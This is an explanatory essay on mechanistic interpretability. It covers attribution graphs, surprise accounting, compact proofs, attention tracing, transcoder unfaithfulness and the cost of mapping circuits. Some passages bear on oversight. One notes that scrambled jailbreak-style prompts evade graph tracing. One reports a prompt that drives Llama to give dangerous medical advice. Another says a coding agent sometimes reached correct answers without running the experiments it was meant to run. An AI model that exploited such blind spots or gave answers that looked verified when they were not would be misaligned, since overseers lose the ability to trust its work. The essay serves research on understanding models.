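The replacement score of 0.61 comes from one graph of the 18-layer model, while the finding that a quarter of prompts gave insight comes from a selection of prompts for Haiku. Multiplying the two gives 15%, but because they come from different models and samples, that figure isn't the share of a model that researchers understand.

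A perfect score wouldn't show that a model has been explained. If researchers use all of a model's neurons as the features, the reconstruction error is zero and the next-token agreement is 100%. The replacement score is also 1.0, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out. But the explanation is just the original model, so nobody has learned how it works. Researchers guard against this by limiting the number of active features and by checking whether people or other models can interpret them. They report those results separately, though, so it is hard to say whether a slightly better fit is worth a much more complicated explanation.

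### Charging for the explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that wants to use explanations of neural networks to predict dangerous behaviour, has proposed a measure that puts both on one scale. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term measures how much the explanation has to specify, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation. Both are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. A lower total means a better explanation.

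ARC demonstrates this on a small logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. There are 2⁸, or 256, possible inputs, and the circuit outputs TRUE for all of them. With no explanation, every output is like a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. One can then notice that the last gate is an OR, which is true for three out of four combinations of random inputs. Noticing this costs one bit, and each output now carries only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. Looking further, one can see that the circuit has two halves and that their gates match up in a regular way:

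| What the explanation points out | Cost in bits | Remaining surprise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates in the two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete because the second half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the first, and one of two opposite statements must be true. The third row is hardly better than the second, because describing the pattern of NOT gates takes almost as much space as it saves. Under this system, a lookup table can count as a good explanation only if there is no shorter one.

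Surprise accounting also gives some indication of when to stop looking for a better explanation, which the other measures do not. The person who built the example knew that it contained no further structure, apart from flukes. In general, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The amount of optimisation would then be something like a total against which to measure understanding, though in bits rather than circuits.

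For a language model, the optimisation is its training, and nobody knows how to do the accounting for that. ARC hopes to write an explanation with adjustable numbers and have a program tune them to minimise the total surprise. It expects that it will need to do this while the model is training, so the method may be hard to apply to existing models. Even for small networks, much of the accounting is still informal.

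### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Another approach is to use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers with one layer of attention and no MLPs that pick the largest number from a list. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers turn the explanation into a program that calculates, from the model's weights, an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation should make this guaranteed accuracy high and the calculation short.

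Two extreme proofs about a model's accuracy require no understanding of the model. One runs the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time. The other states that the accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no time but gives no information. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs between these extremes, using different amounts of knowledge of the model. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes a proof shorter. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation guaranteed a higher accuracy, so the guaranteed accuracy can be used to grade the explanation.

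Shorter proofs are essential for language models, because checking every input is impossible. A computer can easily try all 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

But the shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as small, unstructured errors that compound. A model's parts interfere with each other in many small ways. These effects may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, and the worst cases add up. The researchers also failed to significantly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy. They learned nothing qualitatively new about the model from writing the proofs.

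ARC supported this work but considers proofs unworkable for large networks, because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but they have not proved it. ARC would rather assume that there is no structure until somebody points some out, and make a best guess on that basis. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. In a draft on the same list-reading model, Gabriel Wu estimates the interference instead of assuming the worst case, and his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees did. However, new evidence can overturn such an estimate but not a correct proof.

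No published work appears to give a surprise total or a useful compact proof for a whole language model. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an overview of this line of research, the current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running it on random inputs and counting would. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls its search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet".

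## What current tools cannot see

A completeness score measures how much of a graph comes from error nodes, but it doesn't account for the computation that the graph leaves out or misrepresents. On some prompts, these problems hide the mechanism researchers were looking for. Researchers have partial fixes for most of these problems.

### Why the model attends where it does

Attribution graphs like the one for the Dallas question show what attention heads copy from earlier tokens but not why the heads attend to those tokens, because researchers fix the attention weights at their values from the original run.

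Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong links from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features that promote saying "Sally". It shows that Haiku copied the name, but not why it copied from that token. This is a standard example of what an induction circuit does. Researchers had explained that circuit in toy models in 2021, so the newer method reveals less here than the older one did.

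In another example, Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how Haiku picked out 1945. The usual intervention tests don't help, because researchers hold the attention weights fixed in those too.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill this gap. Before the final normalisation, the weight that a head gives to an earlier token depends on a score:

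score = (Qx) · (Ky)

where x is the vector at the current token, y is the vector at the earlier one, and Q and K are two of the head's matrices. If sparse autoencoders rewrite x and y as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ f₁g₁(Qd₁ · Kd₁) + f₁g₂(Qd₁ · Kd₂) + …

The f's are the features' activities at the current token and the g's are their activities at the earlier one. Constants and reconstruction errors add further terms. Researchers can list the pairs in order of size, but 200 active features at each of the two tokens make 40,000 pairs for a single head.

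The team also calculated how much each head contributes to each link in a graph. This is impractical with transcoders, because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link spans only one layer. With this method, links through the MLPs are no longer linear, and a graph may be less informative about prompts other than the one it was made for.

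The new graphs show how Haiku predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in two steps. At "Sally", some heads attend to the token before it, because features for a first name pair up with features for a title that precedes a name. These heads copy over the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" and copy it, because they respond to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the attention scores of 3–10% of the heads, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead. They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally".

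In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one changed Haiku's answer. But the team could not work out in any depth how Haiku computes these features, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

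The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set does so if they clash. They found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls the banana's colour and then compares it with the stated one. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18+5=23. A graph with frozen attention would not have shown how these heads decide the answer.

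A score for one token only partly explains why a head attended to it, because all the earlier tokens compete for the head's attention. Researchers may also have to look at what lowered the other tokens' scores, and so far they have to do this by hand.

Explaining what an attention head does on one prompt also does not explain what it does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the head behind the multiple-choice answer on a wide range of text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, but the researchers did not have a description precise enough to test. Another head did three unrelated things, one of which was to link the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 this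 way, but the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the lists of feature pairs had revealed this cutoff.

Sometimes a head attends to a position for reasons unrelated to the visible token there. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a", and Luger and colleagues found that the attending head tends to link a place with something that doesn't belong with it. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

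Other groups have tried to make attention itself easier to read:

- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with many small units, much as transcoders replace MLPs. According to Lin and colleagues, Neuronpedia has offered graphs with such units since April 2026 for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For each unit, users can see which pairs of features made it attend where it did.
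- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which a head compares tokens into a few readable parts.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse. In GPT-2, accounting for 90% of the attention's influence in a graph then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads.

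These methods are not yet standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes circuits found with cross-layer transcoders as conditional on attention patterns, which are left unanalysed.

### Dark matter

Error nodes are a more visible gap. An error node feeds into other nodes, but it has no inputs and nobody can interpret it, so any path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues could still follow the interesting part of the computation in most of their published examples.

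Haiku refused when somebody asked it for a macro that steals passwords, in a prompt with scrambled letters and capitals. The graph shows refusal features at the start of its reply, but what set them off can't be traced because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. This is probably because the transcoder's training data contained little text like this. That is a problem for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts on purpose.

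Researchers call the missing activity "dark matter". Some of it must come from features that the dictionary is too small to include, and a larger dictionary would help with those. But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts from an earlier finding that the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder with N features is best described by

error = c + aN^−b

where a, b and c are constants. As the dictionary grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and c remains. If this curve holds for much larger dictionaries, no dictionary of this type will remove all the dark matter.

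The paper also separates the error into a part that a linear function of the layer's activity can predict and a nonlinear remainder. The nonlinear part is harder for another sparse autoencoder to learn, which suggests that it contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could capture. It still worsens the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the model can reduce the nonlinear part somewhat.

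A floor like this would make the forecasts for large dictionaries too optimistic. The transcoders for Qwen3-8B left 27% of the activity unexplained, and a pure power law suggested that halving this share would take about 76 times as many features. If 10 of the 27 percentage points were a permanent floor, it would take several hundred times as many, and with a floor of 14 points it would be impossible. Nobody seems to have measured the floor for these transcoders, and the 2024 results are for sparse autoencoders, so the 10- and 14-point floors only illustrate how much the forecast depends on the floor's size.

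Researchers can avoid error nodes, which hold activity that nobody can break down, by building graphs from the model's own neurons. But most of the neurons in the Dallas graph had no clear role, so this largely replaces one gap in the explanation with another.

### Features that matter because they are off

An attribution graph includes only features that are active on the prompt, so it leaves out any feature whose inactivity explains the answer. The restriction keeps the graph manageable, because the replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features and only about 235 are active on an average token.

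Haiku's "can't answer" features are the best-known case. They are active when a question is about an unknown person, such as the invented Michael Batkin, and features for well-known people such as Michael Jordan switch them off. If Haiku makes up facts about an unknown person, something may have suppressed the "can't answer" features by mistake. But because those features are off, the standard graph shows neither them nor whatever suppressed them.

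The same arithmetic applies to inactive features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from the form of the question and −6 from features for a familiar name. The total is −1, so the −6 keeps the feature off. Anyone who suspects this feature matters can add it to the graph and see these inputs. The hard part is knowing which of the 30 million inactive features to add.

Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person, and looking for features active on at least one of the two. This works well if researchers already have some idea of what might be missing, but it can't reveal a suppressed feature that neither prompt activates.

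They also suggest switching off each active feature in turn to see which inactive ones come on, which requires no such guess. For a 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token, this would take about 4,700 runs, which is a lot for one prompt but feasible. The search would miss a feature suppressed by two others if either one alone is enough to keep it off, and language models often have backups of this kind.

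### Links that do nothing

Many of these problems would be smaller if researchers could read a model's circuits directly from its weights, without choosing a prompt. The main obstacle is interference, which creates strong links between unrelated features.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why superposition makes interference unavoidable. If features share a small space, the links between them must share it too, so strengthening one link also changes others. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained two copies of a tiny network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random values. The useful links were strong in both copies, but the interference differed. In a more realistic version, useful links and interference overlapped in strength, so discarding the weak links would not separate them. Avoiding interference was the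 main reason the Anthropic team had turned to graphs of single prompts.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports the same problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. After "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict "E". But the strongest direct link from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This link can only make predictions worse, though it does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it.

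The model has about 331 million weights when it is written out as links between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each link changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But when they kept only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

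In a random sample, about half of the links improved the model's predictions on average, so the real circuits are not a small set of links hidden among useless ones, at least in these units. By a more generous estimate, 2.4% of the links provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million links in a one-layer model. If every useful link counted as a circuit, even this tiny model would have millions of circuits. Turner and colleagues think that a better filter would not help much, and that researchers need different units in which the same computation takes fewer links.

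For larger models, measuring the effect of every link is too expensive, so researchers use co-activation as a substitute. The formula that Ameisen and colleagues use is

adjusted link = V × average of (a · b) / average of b

where V is the strength of the link according to the weights, a is the activity of the earlier feature and b is the activity of the later one. If the two are never active together, a · b is always zero and the link disappears, however large V is.

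That result is right for "IN" and "utions" but wrong for suppressing links, such as those that switch off the "can't answer" features, because the formula preserves less of a link the more effectively that link suppresses its target.

A possible fix is to measure a link by what the later feature would have done without it. Turner and colleagues used a measure of this kind for some links. One of their features is active on line breaks in computer code. Attention gives it about as much input on spaces as on line breaks, but negative links from the space tokens keep it inactive on spaces. Ranking the links by their effect put these negative links at the top, whereas the strongest positive links, from positions in the text, had suggested a misleading explanation.

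Even with this flaw, co-activation is somewhat useful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seemed to stand for "green". Their adjusted links showed that one led to features for colour codes and the other to features for naming colours, and only suppressing the second changed Haiku's answer about the colour of grass. They then gave a language model ten groups of similar features and asked it to pick out the feature in each group that affects the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 with examples of text that activates each feature and 0.381 when it was also given the links, a modest gain on a small test.

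### Substitutes that work differently

All of these graphs describe a replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original by a different route. In the perturbation tests on the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original differed more with every layer after a change. The sizes of the effects differed more than their directions, especially with large dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model leaves out the step in which the original rescales its activity.

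Their tests of individual circuits are more encouraging but also easier to pass. They typically changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. A graph implies much more detailed predictions than these tests can check.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can go wrong even when it has to match just one layer. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which needs two neurons per number:

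|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned exactly this. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a new feature that recognises this list and produces the whole answer at once. The original layer has no such feature. Training rewards the transcoder for using few features, so it memorises the list and uses one feature instead of three.

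Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, so this could easily happen in practice, although a language model may have memorised some of them too. As a possible fix, Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the layer responds to small changes in its input, and the memorising feature disappeared. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be the right goal in a real model, because superposition adds many small responses that an explanation should ignore.

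Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because a feature in an early layer can write to all the later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from February 2026, argues that training rewards them for skipping steps. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

In a two-layer network with 16 possible inputs, the first layer computes two XORs and the second combines them. Separate transcoders for the two layers learned one step each. A cross-layer transcoder gave the right output for every input without using any second-layer features. Its eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so its graph would show one step although the network takes two.

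The incentive comes from the way training penalizes features. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If a feature writes equally strongly to nine layers, that length is √9, or three, times what it would be for one layer. Nine separate features, one for each layer, would add up to nine times the one-layer penalty. An early feature that is already active can therefore take over work from later layers with little added penalty.

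Real models show signs of this. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers.

The two tools can also give conflicting explanations. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT software licence, including a list of verbs that ends in "sell". According to the separate transcoders, the model produces "sell" by combining general features for lists of present-tense verbs with features for words about selling, whereas according to the cross-layer transcoder it looks the word up. The general verb features were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. They also affect the model's output, since suppressing them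 changed "sell" to "selling". Yet the researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph.

The researchers acknowledge that this is not conclusive. A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for ordinary language. Nobody knows how Gemma recites the licence, so the cross-layer graph could be the correct one. One reader of the original post thought the licence example might just reflect a single missing feature. The researchers replied that the training penalty makes such omissions systematic. Another reader asked for a test on inputs outside the original 16, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters mainly if it leads to wrong predictions about new cases. The researchers liked the idea but pointed out that two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input.

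The researchers think the most promising fix is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. Limiting each feature to the next few layers might work better and would also reduce the compute needed for training, but the researchers have not tested it.

If transcoders do tend to skip steps, a graph that shows a model retrieving an answer in one step is weaker evidence than a graph that shows several, because the model may take intermediate steps that the transcoder leaves out. The step from Dallas to Texas is less doubtful, because a transcoder with this bias is unlikely to add a step that the model doesn't take, and experiments on Haiku itself confirmed this one.

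## What mapping costs in labour and computing

Mapping would take labour even with perfect tools. People needed a few hours to understand each of the graphs Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, even for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours per circuit, a million circuits would take one person about 1,000 working years. Programs can now do much of this work cheaply, but it is hard to tell which of their explanations are right.

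### From a prompt to an accepted circuit

One circuit that Ameisen and colleagues traced completes an invented acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their 18-layer test model continues with "DAG".

Programs do the early steps. The researchers train the dictionary once and reuse it for every later graph of that model. Programs then build the attribution graph for the prompt and prune it, typically leaving about one in 500 links.

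People do most of the remaining work. To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most, checks which tokens it promotes, and looks at the features it connects to. Features for particular words are easy to label, but abstract ones in the middle layers take more work. A program suggested labels, but the team generally found human labels more reliable.

The researchers then group related features into supernodes. For example, three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in a different case or context. They become one group because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt and all three feed the same later features. Another prompt might call for a different grouping. The team tried to cluster features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Some choices are debatable, such as including a feature that responds more strongly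 to the word "synergy" in the Jordan group of a graph about Michael Jordan.

The finished diagram has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. Each path runs from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right position, and from there to "DAG". To test the diagram, the researchers reversed the sign of each feature group's activity in the original model and watched what else changed. Suppressing either the "Digital" group or the "Analytics" group weakened the group that promotes "DA", as expected from the diagram. A program runs these tests, but a person decides which groups to change and how closely the results have to match the diagram.

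Anyone can now do this in a browser. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) announced that Neuronpedia users could change features as well as build graphs. In his example, suppressing the "Texas" group on the Dallas prompt makes the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York. He calls such results strong evidence but not proof. The site lists parts and links, which users have to turn into an explanation themselves. At the time, one of its two models accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens.

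### A thousand working years

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* puts the time to annotate one graph fully by hand at one to two researcher-hours. With 2,000 working hours in a year,

1,000,000 circuits × 2 hours / 2,000 hours per year = 1,000 working years

A team of 50 would need 20 years. The real figure could be much higher, because Anthropic's graphs of Haiku gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. It could also be much lower if people only had to check explanations that a program had written:

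| Assumption | Working years for a million circuits |
| --- | --- |
| One hour per circuit | 500 |
| Two hours per circuit | 1,000 |
| Two hours per graph, with one graph in four succeeding | 4,000 |
| Ten minutes to check a program's explanation | 83 |

Reusing parts would also save time. Suppose a typical circuit has ten groups of features, nine of which researchers have already described while mapping other circuits. If all the mapping time went into describing groups, the total would fall from 1,000 years to 100. But researchers would still have to test how the groups work together, and the same feature can play different roles on different prompts.

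Circuits may also have similar shapes. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* reports that graphs for all types of task share a common structure, built from small wiring patterns. Knowing these patterns might help people read graphs faster, but it would not tell them what a circuit computes, because features with different meanings can be wired in the same way.

A million graphs would probably reveal far fewer than a million different circuits, because common circuits would appear in many of the graphs. Finding a million different circuits would therefore take more graphs than assumed in the table.

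### The price of a dictionary

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in all the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take more computing than training the model had. Ameisen and colleagues later estimated what cross-layer transcoders would cost for two open Google models, in hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip:

| Model | Features | Training text | H100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
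| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion tokens | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion tokens | 3,844 |

At an assumed $3 per hour, computing for the smaller dictionary costs about $630, less than many researchers earn in a day or two. So labour is the main expense for a small model and a modest dictionary.

The computing cost rises steeply for larger dictionaries. These two estimates and the team's own largest dictionaries all use between 300 and 600 tokens of training text per feature. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the size of the dictionary multiplied by the amount of text. If both grow in proportion to the number of features, ten times as many features cost about 100 times as much. (The team increased its training slightly more slowly than that.)

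Google trained Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10²² operations, not counting the larger model it learned from. The dictionary with 2 million features takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1% as many. By the same scaling, a dictionary with 18 million features would take about as many operations as training the model, and one with a billion features would take about 3,000 times as many.

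So the 2024 view looks right if even a small model has a billion features and the method stays the same. But most features are inactive on any given token, and a training program that skipped them could reduce the computing by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 13 for this model. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented this. Researchers who trace circuits through ordinary neurons don't need a dictionary.

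### Programs that find the parts

Researchers first automated the step of deciding which parts belong to a circuit. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, a program that goes through a model's connections one by one, replaces the value each carries, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. Each test requires a run of the model, so testing the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small takes tens of thousands of runs. Later programs estimate these effects from gradients, which is much faster and made it practical to run thousands of circuit searches, including searches for clusters of predictions that nobody had picked by hand.

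These programs output a list of parts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that many automatic methods isolate the important components and connections without interpreting them. The method in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) efficiently finds a subgraph of a chosen size that approximates the full model's output, but it doesn't interpret the subgraph either.

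In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) extended the search to models with up to 70 billion parameters, whereas ACDC ran out of memory on models above 1.4 billion. Their program merges closely connected features into groups, then merges those into larger groups. It searches the largest groups first and examines individual features only where a group looks promising. On modular arithmetic, circuits of 49 to 347 nodes kept 91% of the model's accuracy.

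These circuits are also lists of parts that leave out attention heads. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is partly circular, because it uses the same kind of ablation as the search. They are also unsure whether people can interpret circuits with several hundred nodes.

### Language models that write the descriptions

Labelling features has become cheap. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B read 40 short texts on which a feature is active and describe the pattern. They put the cost at $200 per million features. At that price, labelling all 30 million features in Haiku's replacement model would cost about $6,000.

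Paulo and colleagues scored each label by asking a language model to use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. This works poorly for features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output. For example, one feature makes the model write words to do with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features, they compared the model's output with and without a change to the feature. Their texts were only 32 tokens long, so the labels probably miss features that depend on longer passages. Even perfect labels would describe only the individual features, without explaining how they work together.

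*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also automates the grouping. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, groups a graph's features for about 5 cents when there are 40 to 80 of them and about 60 cents when there are around 585. The researchers compared its groups with those people had made for 15 graphs. They gave another language model a description of each group and ten features, only one of which belonged to the group. It picked the right feature 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for machine groups of roughly similar size.

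The program's groups therefore seem at least as easy to describe, but they may not capture how the model works. The program ignores how features are connected, and its labels on arithmetic were too coarse to show the known pathways.

The researchers also used the program to look for circuits that nobody had thought of. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and a language model chose ten for people to review. Two were interesting. In one, the text describes a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and in a longer continuation the model named the Flathead River. The model may have been planning to mention a river, but this hypothesis still needs to be tested.

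*ADAG* comes closer to one. It groups neurons by which input tokens drive them and which outputs they promote, then writes a description of each group, but the researchers still choose the number of groups by hand. They applied it to a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, a hurried user has five pills left over and calls the model's advice "ridiculous".

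The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its replies. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88%. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. These tests usefully identify two important influences on the answer and what triggers them, but they do not explain every step from the prompt to the advice.

### Agents that run their own experiments

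In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could explain a circuit by designing and running experiments. They built a benchmark of 84 circuits in small transformers whose workings are known in advance. Their agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and tests that hypothesis by changing the component's activity. If the hypothesis fails, the agent tries another.

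The best model for each measure chose the right type of role for 79% of components and identified the right overall task for 83% of circuits. The detailed descriptions were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. These agents can explain mechanisms, but many of their explanations are wrong or incomplete. The circuits also average only about two components, and the agents start with a list of them.

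Most of the problems arose in testing. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but its code ran without errors only 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code did so 93% of the time, but its tests were weaker. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it how to proceed. It changed the model's activity to test a hypothesis in only 15 cases, and in four others it never loaded the model. Yet it identified the overall task as often as the structured agent did, so a correct answer did not show that it had done the experiments.

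In a case study of a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers, human judges rated Claude's descriptions correct for eight of ten components, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's for only one. Gemini often treated signals that merely accompany the right answer as causes of it. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably make fewer coding mistakes. But most circuits in large models have no known answer to compare an explanation with.

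### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

At 5 to 60 cents per graph, a program could annotate a million graphs for $50,000 to $600,000. If people checked each graph for ten minutes, that would take 83 person-years of work, and ten minutes is hardly enough time to repeat the experiments.

Errors also compound across the parts of a circuit. If an agent describes each part correctly 79% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would get every part of a six-part circuit right only 24% of the time (0.79⁶). Researchers could check a random sample instead of all one million explanations. Studying 1,000 circuits for two hours each would take one person a working year and give a good estimate of the error rate, but it would not reveal which of the other 999,000 explanations are wrong.

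One way to test an agent is to have it reproduce circuits that people have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six published circuits with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations were often close to the published ones. But Claude had memorised the Mary-and-John circuit, including the positions of individual heads, and for some other circuits it could guess a plausible explanation without running any experiments.

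The published explanations weren't always reliable either. One described a head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. Agreement with the experts therefore doesn't show that an agent has discovered anything, and an agent that disagrees with them can be right.

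Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of attention heads without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. In four of the five tasks they tried, groupings that did better on this test also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. The test is easy to automate, but it only checks whether heads belong together, so a grouping can pass even if the description of what its heads do is wrong.

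### What a new model changes

A dictionary describes the activity of one model, so a model with new weights needs a new dictionary. Researchers then have to label its features, build new graphs and repeat the tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku was about five months old when Anthropic published its circuits, and the company had already released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a developer replaces its model every six months, finishing 1,000 working years of mapping before the next release would take 2,000 people.

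The tools and test prompts from earlier work carry over to new models, and researchers know what to look for, such as the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, which they have found in several models. Uddin and colleagues compared circuits across models and reported similarities of 0.38 to 0.82, with the highest between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. An old map can suggest where to look in a related model, but researchers still have to confirm that the new circuit works the same way.

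A new dictionary can reopen questions about a circuit that researchers have already studied. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* re-examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Researchers first described this circuit in 2023, when they found neurons that promote years later than the starting year. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and found many relevant ones, but some behaved differently from those neurons. The most influential feature for one of the likely answers promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another affected the output only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire had chosen the features using only the prompt about 1711, which may explain part of the difference, but checking this would take further work.

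## How much a partial map can tell

Because mapping takes so much work, researchers will probably understand only a small part of any frontier model for years. That part might still cover much of what the model does on ordinary text, because models presumably use some circuits far more often than others. A partial map is much less helpful for showing that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism.

### Coverage by count and by use

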